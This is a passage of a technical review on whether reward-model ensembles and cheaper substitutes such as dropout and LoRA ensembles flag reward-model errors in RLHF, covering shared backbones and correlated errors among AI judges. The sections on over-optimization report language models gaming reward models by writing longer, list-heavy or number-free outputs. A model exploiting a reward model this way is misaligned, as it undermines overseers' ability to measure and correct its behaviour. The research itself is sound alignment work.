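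Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) ran this test on image classifiers in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* and found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, whether on chest X-rays, photographs or sketches. Models trained from scratch had clear barriers between them even when both started from the same random weights, so a common starting point is not enough to keep two models in one basin without pretraining.

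The fine-tuned models also had more similar weights and internal features than models trained from scratch. On clip art, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned models was 178, against 822 for two trained from scratch. On X-rays, the similarity of internal features in the first block of layers, where 1 means identical, was 0.82 between fine-tuned models and 0.01 between models trained from scratch. In the last block it was 0.16 and 0.04, so the fine-tuned models' features had diverged considerably near the output.

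The finding most relevant to shared error is that two fine-tuned models had fewer cases in which one was right and the other wrong. This may partly reflect accuracy, since better models make fewer mistakes of any kind, but the images that one model got wrong were also very similar to those the other got wrong.

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses to this similarity. In six comparisons, an ensemble of five image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model was 0.17 to 2.42 percentage points less accurate than an ensemble of five with separately pretrained backbones. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, found a similar gap across 19 image tasks. Accuracy was 74.9% when the members differed only in fine-tuning seed and 76.5% when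 their backbones came from different pretraining seeds, though some of that gap may come from learning rates, which varied only in the second ensemble. In the notation above, separate pretraining turns part of b into d, which averaging can reduce.

The best evidence that reward models fine-tuned from one language model share a common basin is that averaging the weights of several of them produces a single working reward model, as Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) showed in *WARM*. Averaging usually fails with two unrelated networks, because units that do the same job can be in different positions in each. Ramé and colleagues say it works here only because the shared pretraining limits how far the models diverge.

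They checked this on small reward models for summaries of Reddit posts, with preference labels from a larger language model. The test set contained 92,000 comparisons of summaries written by different models from those that wrote the training summaries. Each reward model alone was about 76% accurate, and every blend of two was at least as accurate as the average of their separate accuracies, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. This held when the two models differed in data order, in learning rate or in the stage of earlier training they started from.

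The blends were also about as accurate as an ordinary ensemble that averages the two models' predictions. In a linear model, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the predictions, so we would expect this result if reward models behave almost linearly in the region between ensemble members, as in the kernel view. But overall accuracy is a coarse check, because two methods can have the same accuracy and still differ on individual pairs.

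Reward models can be linearly connected and still disagree. For example, any two linear heads on the same frozen features are linearly connected because their loss is convex, but they can score the same response differently. In WARM, the averages did better than the separate models because the members' errors were partly different. Ramé and colleagues describe a trade-off in which members must be close enough to average but different enough for averaging to help.

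Another experiment by Ramé and colleagues helps show how the runs differ. They swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 25% of the training pairs and retrained. An ordinary ensemble, which averages predictions, reproduced many of these wrong labels, while averaging the weights reproduced far fewer. To explain this, they use a simplified model in which each run learns feature j with probability p_j. Averaging predictions gives the feature an influence proportional to p_j, whereas averaging weights makes it proportional to p_j². Weight averaging therefore gives less influence to features that only some runs learn, which are useful mainly for memorizing wrong labels.

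In the same simplified model, feature j adds an amount proportional to p_j(1 − p_j) to the variance between the members. This amount is largest when half the runs learn the feature and zero when all or none do. Disagreement between the members therefore can't reveal a flaw that every run shares, such as rewarding length or failing to notice false claims.

Ramé and colleagues suggest that features learned in every run are the ones that generalize, by analogy with research on causes that keep their effects across different environments. The analogy is weak for runs with the same backbone and the same labels. They also note that tired labelers may judge by length, bullet points or politeness. A reward model could learn any of these in every run, and weight averaging would then preserve the mistake. Some of the disagreement in an ordinary ensemble may come only from members memorizing different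 wrong labels.

### Wider networks disagree less

Larger models may add to the problem by making the individual errors smaller. Andreas Kirsch, in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse". He first considers a case where it is certain to happen, in which a large ensemble is divided into groups of M models and disagreement is measured between the groups' average predictions. If the variance between single models is s², the variance between group averages is s²/M, which approaches zero as the groups grow, even on inputs where all the groups are wrong. Models within each group still disagree, but that disagreement is not counted in this measure.

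Kirsch demonstrated this by training 24 image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs and dividing them into groups of equal size, from 24 single classifiers to two groups of 12. On photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training set, the mutual information between groups fell as the groups grew. It also gradually became less useful for telling these photographs from familiar ones.

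Kirsch's hypothesis is that a wide network does something similar internally, since each layer adds up the contributions of many units. The test used ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits at various widths. The wider networks had less mutual information on digits and also on pictures of clothing, which they had never seen, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Yet disagreement became slightly better at separating clothing from digits. A collapse in the amount of disagreement therefore need not spoil the ranking. (Kirsch cites other researchers who did find a marked deterioration with similar networks on photographs.)

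If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch trained ten masks for one of the widest digit networks, each keeping only some of the rows and columns of every weight matrix. The training favored masks that differed from one another and still gave a low loss. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width, but they were worse than the intact network at detecting clothing by total entropy.

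For larger vision models, Kirsch formed ensembles from image regions instead of masks. These models average over the regions just before the output, so removing that step gives a separate prediction for each region. In ResNet models, disagreement between regions identified unreliable predictions better than the original model's entropy did, but calibration was worse. Kirsch calls the overall results "mixed but promising" and says they are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

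None of these experiments used a language model. The digit networks also started from random weights, so their agreement can't have come from a shared backbone. If the same effect occurs in reward models, it reduces s without changing b, so the ensemble looks more certain but is no more accurate. Gleave and Irving's results show no sign that the effect harms the ranking, since their correlations were slightly higher with larger backbones.

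### When the seed changes what a model learns

Some language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model do behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies behaved differently on a diagnostic set of sentences designed to catch models that use shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words will accept both conclusions.

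Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for barriers between these models. The models' training differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the new final layer and the order of the examples. The researchers blended pairs of models drawn from the five that resisted the word-overlap shortcut best and the five that resisted it worst. Models from the same group were well connected, but there was a barrier between the groups, which appeared in the loss on ordinary test sentences as well as on the diagnostic ones.

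When the researchers clustered the models by the barriers between them, they found a larger basin of models that were sensitive to sentence structure and a smaller one of models that treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. They also found separate basins in models trained to recognize paraphrases and to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Longer training did not bring the groups together. A few paraphrase models near the boundary moved into the larger basin, but those well inside either basin settled more firmly there.

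These results contradict the simple claim that a shared backbone keeps all fine-tuned models in one basin. They also describe a case in which disagreement would indicate uncertainty. Suppose four members of an ensemble use sentence structure and one uses word overlap. In the dog and cat example, the four might give a probability of 0.05 that the false conclusion follows, and the fifth 0.95. The variance is 0.13, close to that of an ensemble split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. On ordinary sentences, where both rules give the right answer, the variance would be near zero.

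A larger ensemble also helps more here than the earlier formula implies, because the errors are far from normally distributed. If one seed in five leads to the less common rule, no member learns that rule in 51% of ensembles of 3 and 33% of ensembles of 5. With 42 members, this would almost never happen.

It's not obvious why Ramé and colleagues found reward models in one basin while Juneja and colleagues found BERT models in two. The final layer may be one reason. Ramé and colleagues trained it on its own before fine-tuning the rest, specifically to keep the models connected, whereas the BERT models started with random final layers. The number of models also matters. Each curve that Ramé and colleagues published is for a single pair of reward models, and if one seed in five led to a different basin, a random pair would still land in the same basin 68% of the time. The tasks also differ,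 because two rules can be equally good at judging ordinary sentences, but there may be no such pair of rules for scoring summaries.

Like the BERT models, Gleave and Irving's reward models started with random final layers, and their training did nothing to keep the members connected. Each member also trained on a different half of the data. If seeds alone were enough to make reward models learn usefully different rules, this ensemble should have benefited, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its error. Either the members learned mostly the same rules, or the rules they differed on did not cause most of their mistakes.

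Whether a shared backbone forces reward models to agree depends on how much training can change and on whether more than one rule fits the labels. Ensemble members agree completely if the backbone is frozen and their regularized linear heads are trained to convergence on the same data. They also agree almost completely on a pair of responses with nearly identical gradients, if fine-tuning stays close to the kernel view. Outside these cases, members can learn different rules when the backbone supports two or more that fit the training labels about equally well and random variation is large enough to determine which one each member learns. They will then disagree on inputs where those rules give different answers.

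If the labels favor a wrong rule, changing the seed is unlikely to stop a reward model from learning it. Suppose labelers consistently choose the longer of two summaries, even when it is less accurate. Rewarding length then fits the data better than rewarding accuracy, so training pushes every member toward rewarding length, whatever its initial weights. Adding a member with a separately pretrained backbone would not remove this error either, because that member would learn from the same labels.

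## Do members with different pretraining disagree more usefully?

Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that share a backbone with reward models whose backbones were pretrained separately, a comparison missing from Gleave and Irving's study. They pretrained five models from scratch in T5, a family of Google language models, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set each model's initial weights and the sample of text it drew from a common web corpus. They then fine-tuned each backbone five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. Five reward models from one backbone make a fine-tune ensemble, and one from each of the five backbones makes a pretrain ensemble.

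For two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing chatbot replies, the reward models learned from human preference pairs. For the third, summarizing news articles factually, they learned from pairs of texts labeled by whether one supports the other.

The seeds made almost no difference to accuracy on held-out pairs that resembled the training data. On average, the 25 largest models agreed with labelers on 71.4% of the Reddit pairs (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% of the chatbot pairs (standard deviation 0.6 points).

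### Disagreement on new responses

The models differed more when choosing between newly written responses. For each prompt, a language model wrote n responses and each reward model picked the one it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-n. With two summaries to choose from, the largest reward models disagreed 14.1% of the time if they shared a backbone and 21.9% if they were pretrained separately. For the smallest models, the rates were 10% and 19%. With 64 summaries, the largest models disagreed 57% of the time with a shared backbone and 74% with separate pretraining, while random choices would disagree over 98% of the time.

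The gap narrowed with size because larger models from the same backbone disagreed more with one another. Disagreement fell as Kirsch's digit networks grew, but these reward models show no sign of that collapse, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

More disagreement is useful only if it occurs where the models are wrong. In an experiment, one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, and other reward models rescored its picks. The first model gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a summary chosen at random. The highest of 64 scores is usually too high, because choosing it favors summaries that the model overrates. Other reward models from the same backbone gave the picks an average of 2.63, and those from different backbones gave them 2.35. Models with the same backbone thus revealed an overestimate of 0.25 points, less than half of the 0.53 revealed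 by models with different backbones. The true overestimate may be larger than 0.53, since models with different backbones can still overrate the same summary.

### Gains from averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues then used whole ensembles to select responses, either by the members' average score or by that average minus one standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model rated the chosen response above one from the same language model without selection.

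| Task and size | Single model | Fine-tune, average | Fine-tune, with penalty | Pretrain, average | Pretrain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Chatbot, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| Chatbot, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
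| Chatbot, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row. On summaries at the largest size, averaging five models with separate backbones gained 4.7 points over a single model, compared with 2.0 for five models from one backbone. The results also give some support to Gleave and Irving's idea of replacing one large model with several smaller, separately pretrained ones. Five models of 770 million parameters did about as well on summaries as a single model of 3 billion (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on the chatbot task. But five of the smallest models did much worse on summaries than a single model of 770 million (72.1% against 79.2%) and slightly worse on the chatbot task (75.2% against 75.9%).

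The judge had been trained on the same human labels as the models it judged, so it could make the same mistakes. As a check, the researchers used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those labels, to compare the responses from the largest models. Single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles. The advantage of pretrain over fine-tune ensembles was significant on summaries but not on the chatbot task.

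None of these tests reports the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which Gleave and Irving measured. The penalty columns are the nearest substitute, because subtracting disagreement should have improved the choices if it marked the overrated responses. The penalty added 1.0 point for the smallest pretrain ensemble on summaries, changed little in the other summary rows and lowered the win rate in every comparison on the chatbot task. The researchers tried only one strength of penalty, so a weaker one might have done better. Still, nearly all of the benefit came from averaging rather than from the penalty.

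Averaging can help even when disagreement says nothing about which responses are wrong. Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt has variance 1, the error that all members share has variance B, and each member's own error has variance S. If all three are independent and normally distributed, and we pick the response with the highest average score from K members, its expected true quality is proportional to

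1 / √(1 + B + S/K)

With B and S both at 0.5, this is 0.71 for one member and 0.79 for five, which is 12% higher. Yet the members' expected disagreement is the same for every response, so it can't help find the errors. Suppose separate pretraining moves half of the shared error into the members' own errors, so that B is 0.25 and S is 0.75. A single member still reaches 0.71, but five now reach 0.85, which is 20% higher. The best-of-n results are consistent with this, but they would look much the same whether or not the extra disagreement was a good guide to error.

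### Mistakes that every member rewards

Best-of-n with 64 candidates is a mild test because the language model itself does not change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model trains on the reward model's scores and gradually learns to produce whatever scores well. If the reward model scores some poor responses too highly, training tends to make those responses more common. This is called reward hacking, or over-optimization when the scores keep rising while true quality falls. Developers usually limit it with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point.

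Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models with penalties of different strengths. With the smallest reward models on the chatbot task, halving the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models and from 1.50 to 0.04 for a fine-tune ensemble. The score for a pretrain ensemble fell much less, from 1.75 to 1.22. Subtracting the standard deviation made the pretrain ensemble's drop larger, from 1.70 to 0.64. With the largest reward models, the pretrain ensemble's score kept rising as the penalty weakened, although PaLM 2 detected more over-optimization than the T5 judge did.

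Using pretrain ensembles of the 770-million-parameter size, the researchers also looked for habits that the trained language models had picked up. On the chatbot task, about half of the replies turned into lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and rejected replies in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. In the news task, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became short and left out most of their numbers, which gave them fewer chances to get a number wrong.

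Labels could explain part of this. Labelers slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, and training exaggerated both preferences. As argued in the previous section, separate pretraining can't remove an error that comes from the labels. The lists are harder to explain by the labels, because they were no more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones.

Of the five language models trained with one ensemble member each, only three produced lists about half the time. The reward models used for the other two may have given lists less credit, or those language models may not have learned the habit in training. In the first case, averaging the ensemble's scores discarded some useful disagreement. These tests used only the average score, so they do not show whether penalizing disagreement would have reduced the lists.

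One proposed explanation for the shared failures is how ensembles behave far from their training data. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, where there are training examples on both sides. RLHF pushes responses far from that boundary, into regions where all members may extrapolate the same trend.

A small calculation shows how the members' disagreement can fail to reveal such a trend. Suppose every member has learned to reward length, by an average of 0.1 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across members. If one summary is 10 words longer than its rival, the margin is 1 and the members' probabilities that people prefer the longer one are about 0.73, with a spread of 0.02. If it is 60 words longer, the margin is 6 and the probabilities are about 0.998, with a spread of only 0.0015. The spread in probability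 has fallen by more than 90%, although the training data contains no comparisons between summaries so different in length. The spread of the margins does grow, from 0.1 to 0.6, but only in proportion to the margin. Subtracting one standard deviation therefore removes a tenth of the reward for length in either case, which leaves an incentive to write more.

### Why another study found that ensembles nearly solved the problem

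*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion with fine-tune ensembles alone. Its five reward models shared a backbone from the Pythia family of open models and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the final layer's initial weights and the order of the examples.

Besides averaging the members' scores, the researchers tested two cautious methods: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance between members from the average. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, the cautious methods showed no over-optimization, but the plain average did over-optimize when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. All three methods improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels.

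In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only with an added KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the results.

A larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than people, labeled the training pairs in this study and also judged the final responses. This makes true quality easy to measure, but it removes one source of shared error. If the gold model is biased toward long replies, a reward model that learns the same bias is counted as correct. When Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and then examined the responses, summaries that had doubled in length looked like a failure.

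The noise was also unusually easy for an ensemble to handle. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the mistakes did not favor any particular kind of response. Each training run could fit these mistakes differently, so much of the resulting error on new responses would differ between members. Human mistakes that consistently favor one kind of response, such as the longer answer, mislead every member in the same way.

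Disagreement between members carried useful information in this setting. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold when reinforcement learning used the average score, but only about 20% when it penalized variance. Penalizing variance is expected to limit it, but the gold model's scores were better too. The cautious methods worked because at least one member usually didn't score a response too high when the others did, so they offer no protection when all five score it too high.

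Coste and colleagues tracked quality during a single training run, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained to convergence at each strength of KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a checkpoint from partway through training may not yet have the highest reward possible at that distance from the starting model. The two studies also differ in labels and type of reward model, and no experiment has varied these three factors one at a time.

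### Would different pretraining data help more?

The T5 backbones shared an architecture and a corpus, so the experiment tests only the effect of changing the pretraining seed. Models pretrained on different data might share less error. Mustafa and colleagues tried this with image classifiers. They pretrained some backbones on the whole collection with different seeds, and others as specialists, each on one branch of its categories, such as animals or food.

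On average, pretraining members on different data improved accuracy no more than pretraining them with different seeds. Over 19 tasks, ensembles of specialists averaged 76.4% accuracy and ensembles of generalists 76.5%. The specialists did better on everyday photographs (82.2% against 81.3%) and worse on tasks such as judging the arrangement of objects (66.8% against 67.7%).

Separate pretraining seemed to matter more when the test images were unlike the training images. Ensembles with varied pretraining beat those that varied only the fine-tuning by 1.2 points on the 19 tasks and by 2.2 points on altered versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The two figures come from different training sets, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the T5 results, where backbones differed mainly on new responses. Mustafa and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test whether disagreement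 predicted error.

### Models from different developers

Backbones from different companies differ in architecture, data and method, so they ought to be the best case for independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

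Some agreement on wrong answers is expected, since a well-written question includes a tempting wrong answer, but agreement also rose with accuracy. On the first leaderboard, it was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture had a larger effect than accuracy. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

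This measure doesn't work for preference pairs. A pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does carry over:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 90% of pairs would agree on 82% by chance (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, from a set of 130, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to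 follow instructions.

We can apply the simple version to the largest T5 reward models, which are 71.4% accurate. If their errors were independent, two models would agree on 59% of summary pairs. Models with a shared backbone agreed on 85.9%, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.65, and models with different backbones agreed on 78.1%, which corresponds to 0.46. These estimates are rough because the accuracy comes from human-labeled pairs and the agreement from new summaries. Noisy labels also inflate both similarities, because when a labeler makes an odd choice, two models that correctly predict the usual preference are both marked wrong. Even so, separate pretraining seems to have removed less than a third of the similarity.

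Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured error correlations on preference pairs directly. They used language models as judges, which means prompting them to compare two responses instead of training them to output a score. To express the results, they use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

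where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges made from five open models, each with two prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right on about 92% of the pairs but had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as several versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

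By the same formula, five T5 reward models would count as about 1.4 with a shared backbone and 1.8 with separate ones. Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges from one open model with different seeds. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so a new backbone helped more than a new seed here too.

The high correlation between the frontier judges may be partly due to mistakes in the benchmark. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and two judges each make independent mistakes on another 4% of pairs. Both judges will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Wrong labels make up a much smaller share of the apparent errors of a judge that is right only 65% of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping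 up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the open models, but this doesn't rule out a larger effect among the frontier ones. They say their experiment does not identify the cause.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) addresses the problem of bad labels, at least for another task, by using examples that 100 people had labeled. Nine judges from seven model families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. On a set of preference pairs, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

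Selecting labels by disagreement can miss errors that all the judges share. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 examples, and the human majority disagreed with them on 29 of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Ranking examples by disagreement would put those 29 last, together with the 290 that the judges got right.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge built on different backbones. It lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training data and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate them.

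Adding weaker models can reduce the correlation between members' errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier and open judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. A weak member can disagree because it is wrong where the others are right. If that disagreement determined which pairs to label, the labels would mostly correct the weak member, so a low error correlation alone doesn't make disagreement useful.

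### Values inherited from the backbone

Using backbones from different developers should help with one kind of error, the biases that reward models inherit from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while models built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained backbones already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

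The researchers then trained their own reward models on the two backbones with identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training on 77,000 pairs but did not close. With another dataset, removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took around 100,000 pairs. A third backbone, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

More preference data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, so the gap reflected at least some epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble with both backbones would disagree about these words and could direct labelers to them. An ensemble fine-tuned only from Gemma would probably prefer "love" regardless of seed, and its agreement would look like evidence about what people value. Five Gemma-style models pretrained separately on the same text might well agree too, if the preference comes from the text.

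These findings are compatible with the high error correlations between models from different companies, because models can share many mistakes on questions with a right answer and still differ on values that their preference data hardly cover. But Christian and colleagues tested mostly one-word answers and did not check whether disagreement between the backbones predicted errors on ordinary preference pairs.

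## Do dropout and cheaper substitutes for an ensemble do better?

A pretrain ensemble of five reward models requires five rounds of pretraining. A fine-tune ensemble avoids the repeated pretraining but still requires training, storing and running five full-sized models. Several methods that use fewer resources get their spread of predictions from a single backbone.

### How Monte Carlo dropout works

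Dropout guards against overfitting by switching off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Their method runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance estimates its uncertainty. The method works on any model trained with dropout, without further training, and the passes can run in parallel.

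They justified the method by showing that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. On this reading, each pass is a sample from the kind of distribution that an ensemble's members approximate.

In one test of dropout, researchers trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and asked for predictions far beyond the data. One network predicted an implausible value with high confidence when dropout was off, and turning dropout on widened the spread but left the prediction implausible. For a network with a different activation function, the researchers had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible, so the size of the spread depends on the architecture as well as the data.

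For a reward model with a linear final layer, we can work out the spread by hand. The score is a weighted sum of features z with weights w. Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p, which keeps the average score unchanged. If both responses in a pair get the same random mask, the variance of the reward margin is

p/(1 − p) × Σ w_j² Δz_j²

where Δz_j is the difference between the two responses in feature j. (Gal and Ghahramani use p for the chance of keeping a unit, not of dropping it.) With a separate mask for each response, even two identical responses would appear to differ.

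In one example, p is 0.1 and two features each have a weight of 1. In a clear pair, A is better by 2 on both features, so the margin is 4 and the probability that A wins is 0.98. In a tied pair, A is 0.2 better on one feature and 0.2 worse on the other, so the margin is 0. The formula gives the margin a variance of 0.89 for the clear pair and 0.009 for the tied one, which makes the clear pair look a hundred times less certain.

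The clear pair still looks less certain than the tied one after we convert margins to probabilities, even though the sigmoid is nearly flat at a margin of 4. With two features there are only four possible masks, so we can calculate the standard deviation of the probability exactly. It is 0.057 for the clear pair and 0.023 for the tied one. The clear pair has the larger value mainly because one pass in a hundred switches off both features and gives a probability of 0.5. A common shortcut, which multiplies the standard deviation of the margin by the slope of the sigmoid, gives 0.017 for the clear pair and 0.024 for the tied one. This makes the tied pair look less certain, but the shortcut is inaccurate when the spread is this large.

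The order reverses if many features contribute to the margin. Suppose 100 features each add 0.04 to the clear pair's margin, while in the tied pair half of them add 0.04 and half subtract it. Both margins then have a variance of 0.018, but the standard deviation of the probability is about 0.002 for the clear pair and 0.033 for the tied one. The ranking of the two pairs therefore depends on whether the spread is measured in the margin or the probability, and on how many features contribute. Neither indicates how likely the model is to be wrong.

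### More data need not reduce the spread

In the earlier example of linear heads, the weights had a variance of 0.01 for relevance, which often differed between training summaries, and 0.25 for formality, which rarely did. Suppose the average weights were 1 for relevance and 0.1 for formality. Dropout at p = 0.1 would give these weights variances of 0.11 and 0.001, so the estimated uncertainty would be far higher for relevance, even though it had plenty of data. If a feature never varied in training and its weight shrank to zero, dropout would give that weight a variance of zero.

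Ian Osband objected to dropout as a measure of uncertainty in 2016, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof that the spread of dropout predictions need not shrink as the training data grow. If every training example is copied a thousand times, the average loss stays the same, so the weights that minimize it and the spread of the predictions stay the same too. The researchers call the result "somewhat contrived", but the weakness is real because the developer sets the dropout rate and the data do not change it. If a prediction is the sum of ten equal units and the dropout rate is 0.1, the standard deviation is always about 10.5% of the prediction, whether the weights come from ten examples or ten million.

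Dropout has some tendency to give lower uncertainty on familiar inputs. The network trains with random units missing, so it can lower its loss by encoding a useful signal in many redundant units. On inputs like the training data, its predictions then vary less as different units are dropped. But this reduction depends on redundancy, not directly on the number of labels.

This matters for active learning, which collects labels in rounds. Once labelers have judged many pairs of one kind, the uncertainty about that kind should fall relative to the rest. If it doesn't, the acquisition rule will keep selecting pairs whose labels add little information. Dropout did poorly in a related test by Osband and colleagues, in which an agent had to seek out actions with uncertain rewards.

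One remedy, from *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), is to learn the dropout rate from the data so that the uncertainty can change as more data arrive. Osband and colleagues accept that this eventually improves the approximation to exact Bayesian inference, but point out that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it gets.

Dropout can also miss gaps in the middle of the data. Foong and colleagues (2019) proved that, for some simple datasets, a standard type of network with one hidden layer and dropout can't both fit two well-separated clusters confidently and be more uncertain between them. The proof does not cover deep networks such as language models. With dropout on a linear head, the variance is a weighted sum of squares, so halfway between two inputs it can't exceed the larger of its values at those inputs, however little data lies between them.

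Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found that the Bayesian justification for dropout can involve an undefined or pathological posterior and an ill-defined objective. Dropout may still be a useful heuristic, but the case for it has to come from tests.

### Small heads, adapters and a Bayesian layer

A head ensemble takes only slightly more compute to run than a single model, because the backbone processes each response once and several small networks score the resulting features. The version in *RewardUQ* has 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. If the backbone supplies 2,560 features, the 20 heads together have about 7 million weights, a tiny number compared with the billions in a large model.

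These heads start from different random weights, and a penalty can keep each one near its starting point so that they stay different. Because they are nonlinear, they can combine the features in different ways even though they train on the same labels, whereas regularized linear heads would all reach the same solution. But they all use the same frozen features, so they can't disagree about a quality that those features leave out.

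Each member of a LoRA ensemble can change the backbone's features because it adds its own low-rank update to the weight matrices. For a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix, a rank-16 update adds about 82,000 weights instead of 6.6 million. *RewardUQ* trained eight such members, each with its own linear head. If a false claim in a summary has only a faint effect on the backbone's final features, an adapter could learn to amplify that effect, but a head on frozen features may not be able to.

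But all the adapters start from the same pretrained weights and learn from the same labels, so they can share errors just as the members of a fine-tuned ensemble can. They also save more memory than running time, because each adapter changes the calculations inside the backbone and eight members still need eight passes through it.

A Bayesian linear head uses a single head and calculates the spread with a formula. It begins with the assumption that each weight is probably near zero, with variance 1/λ, and then finds the weights that best fit the labels. Around that solution it places a normal distribution, known as a Laplace approximation. In *RewardUQ*, the inverse of the distribution's covariance matrix is

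H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the training pairs, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The uncertainty about a response with features z is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z)

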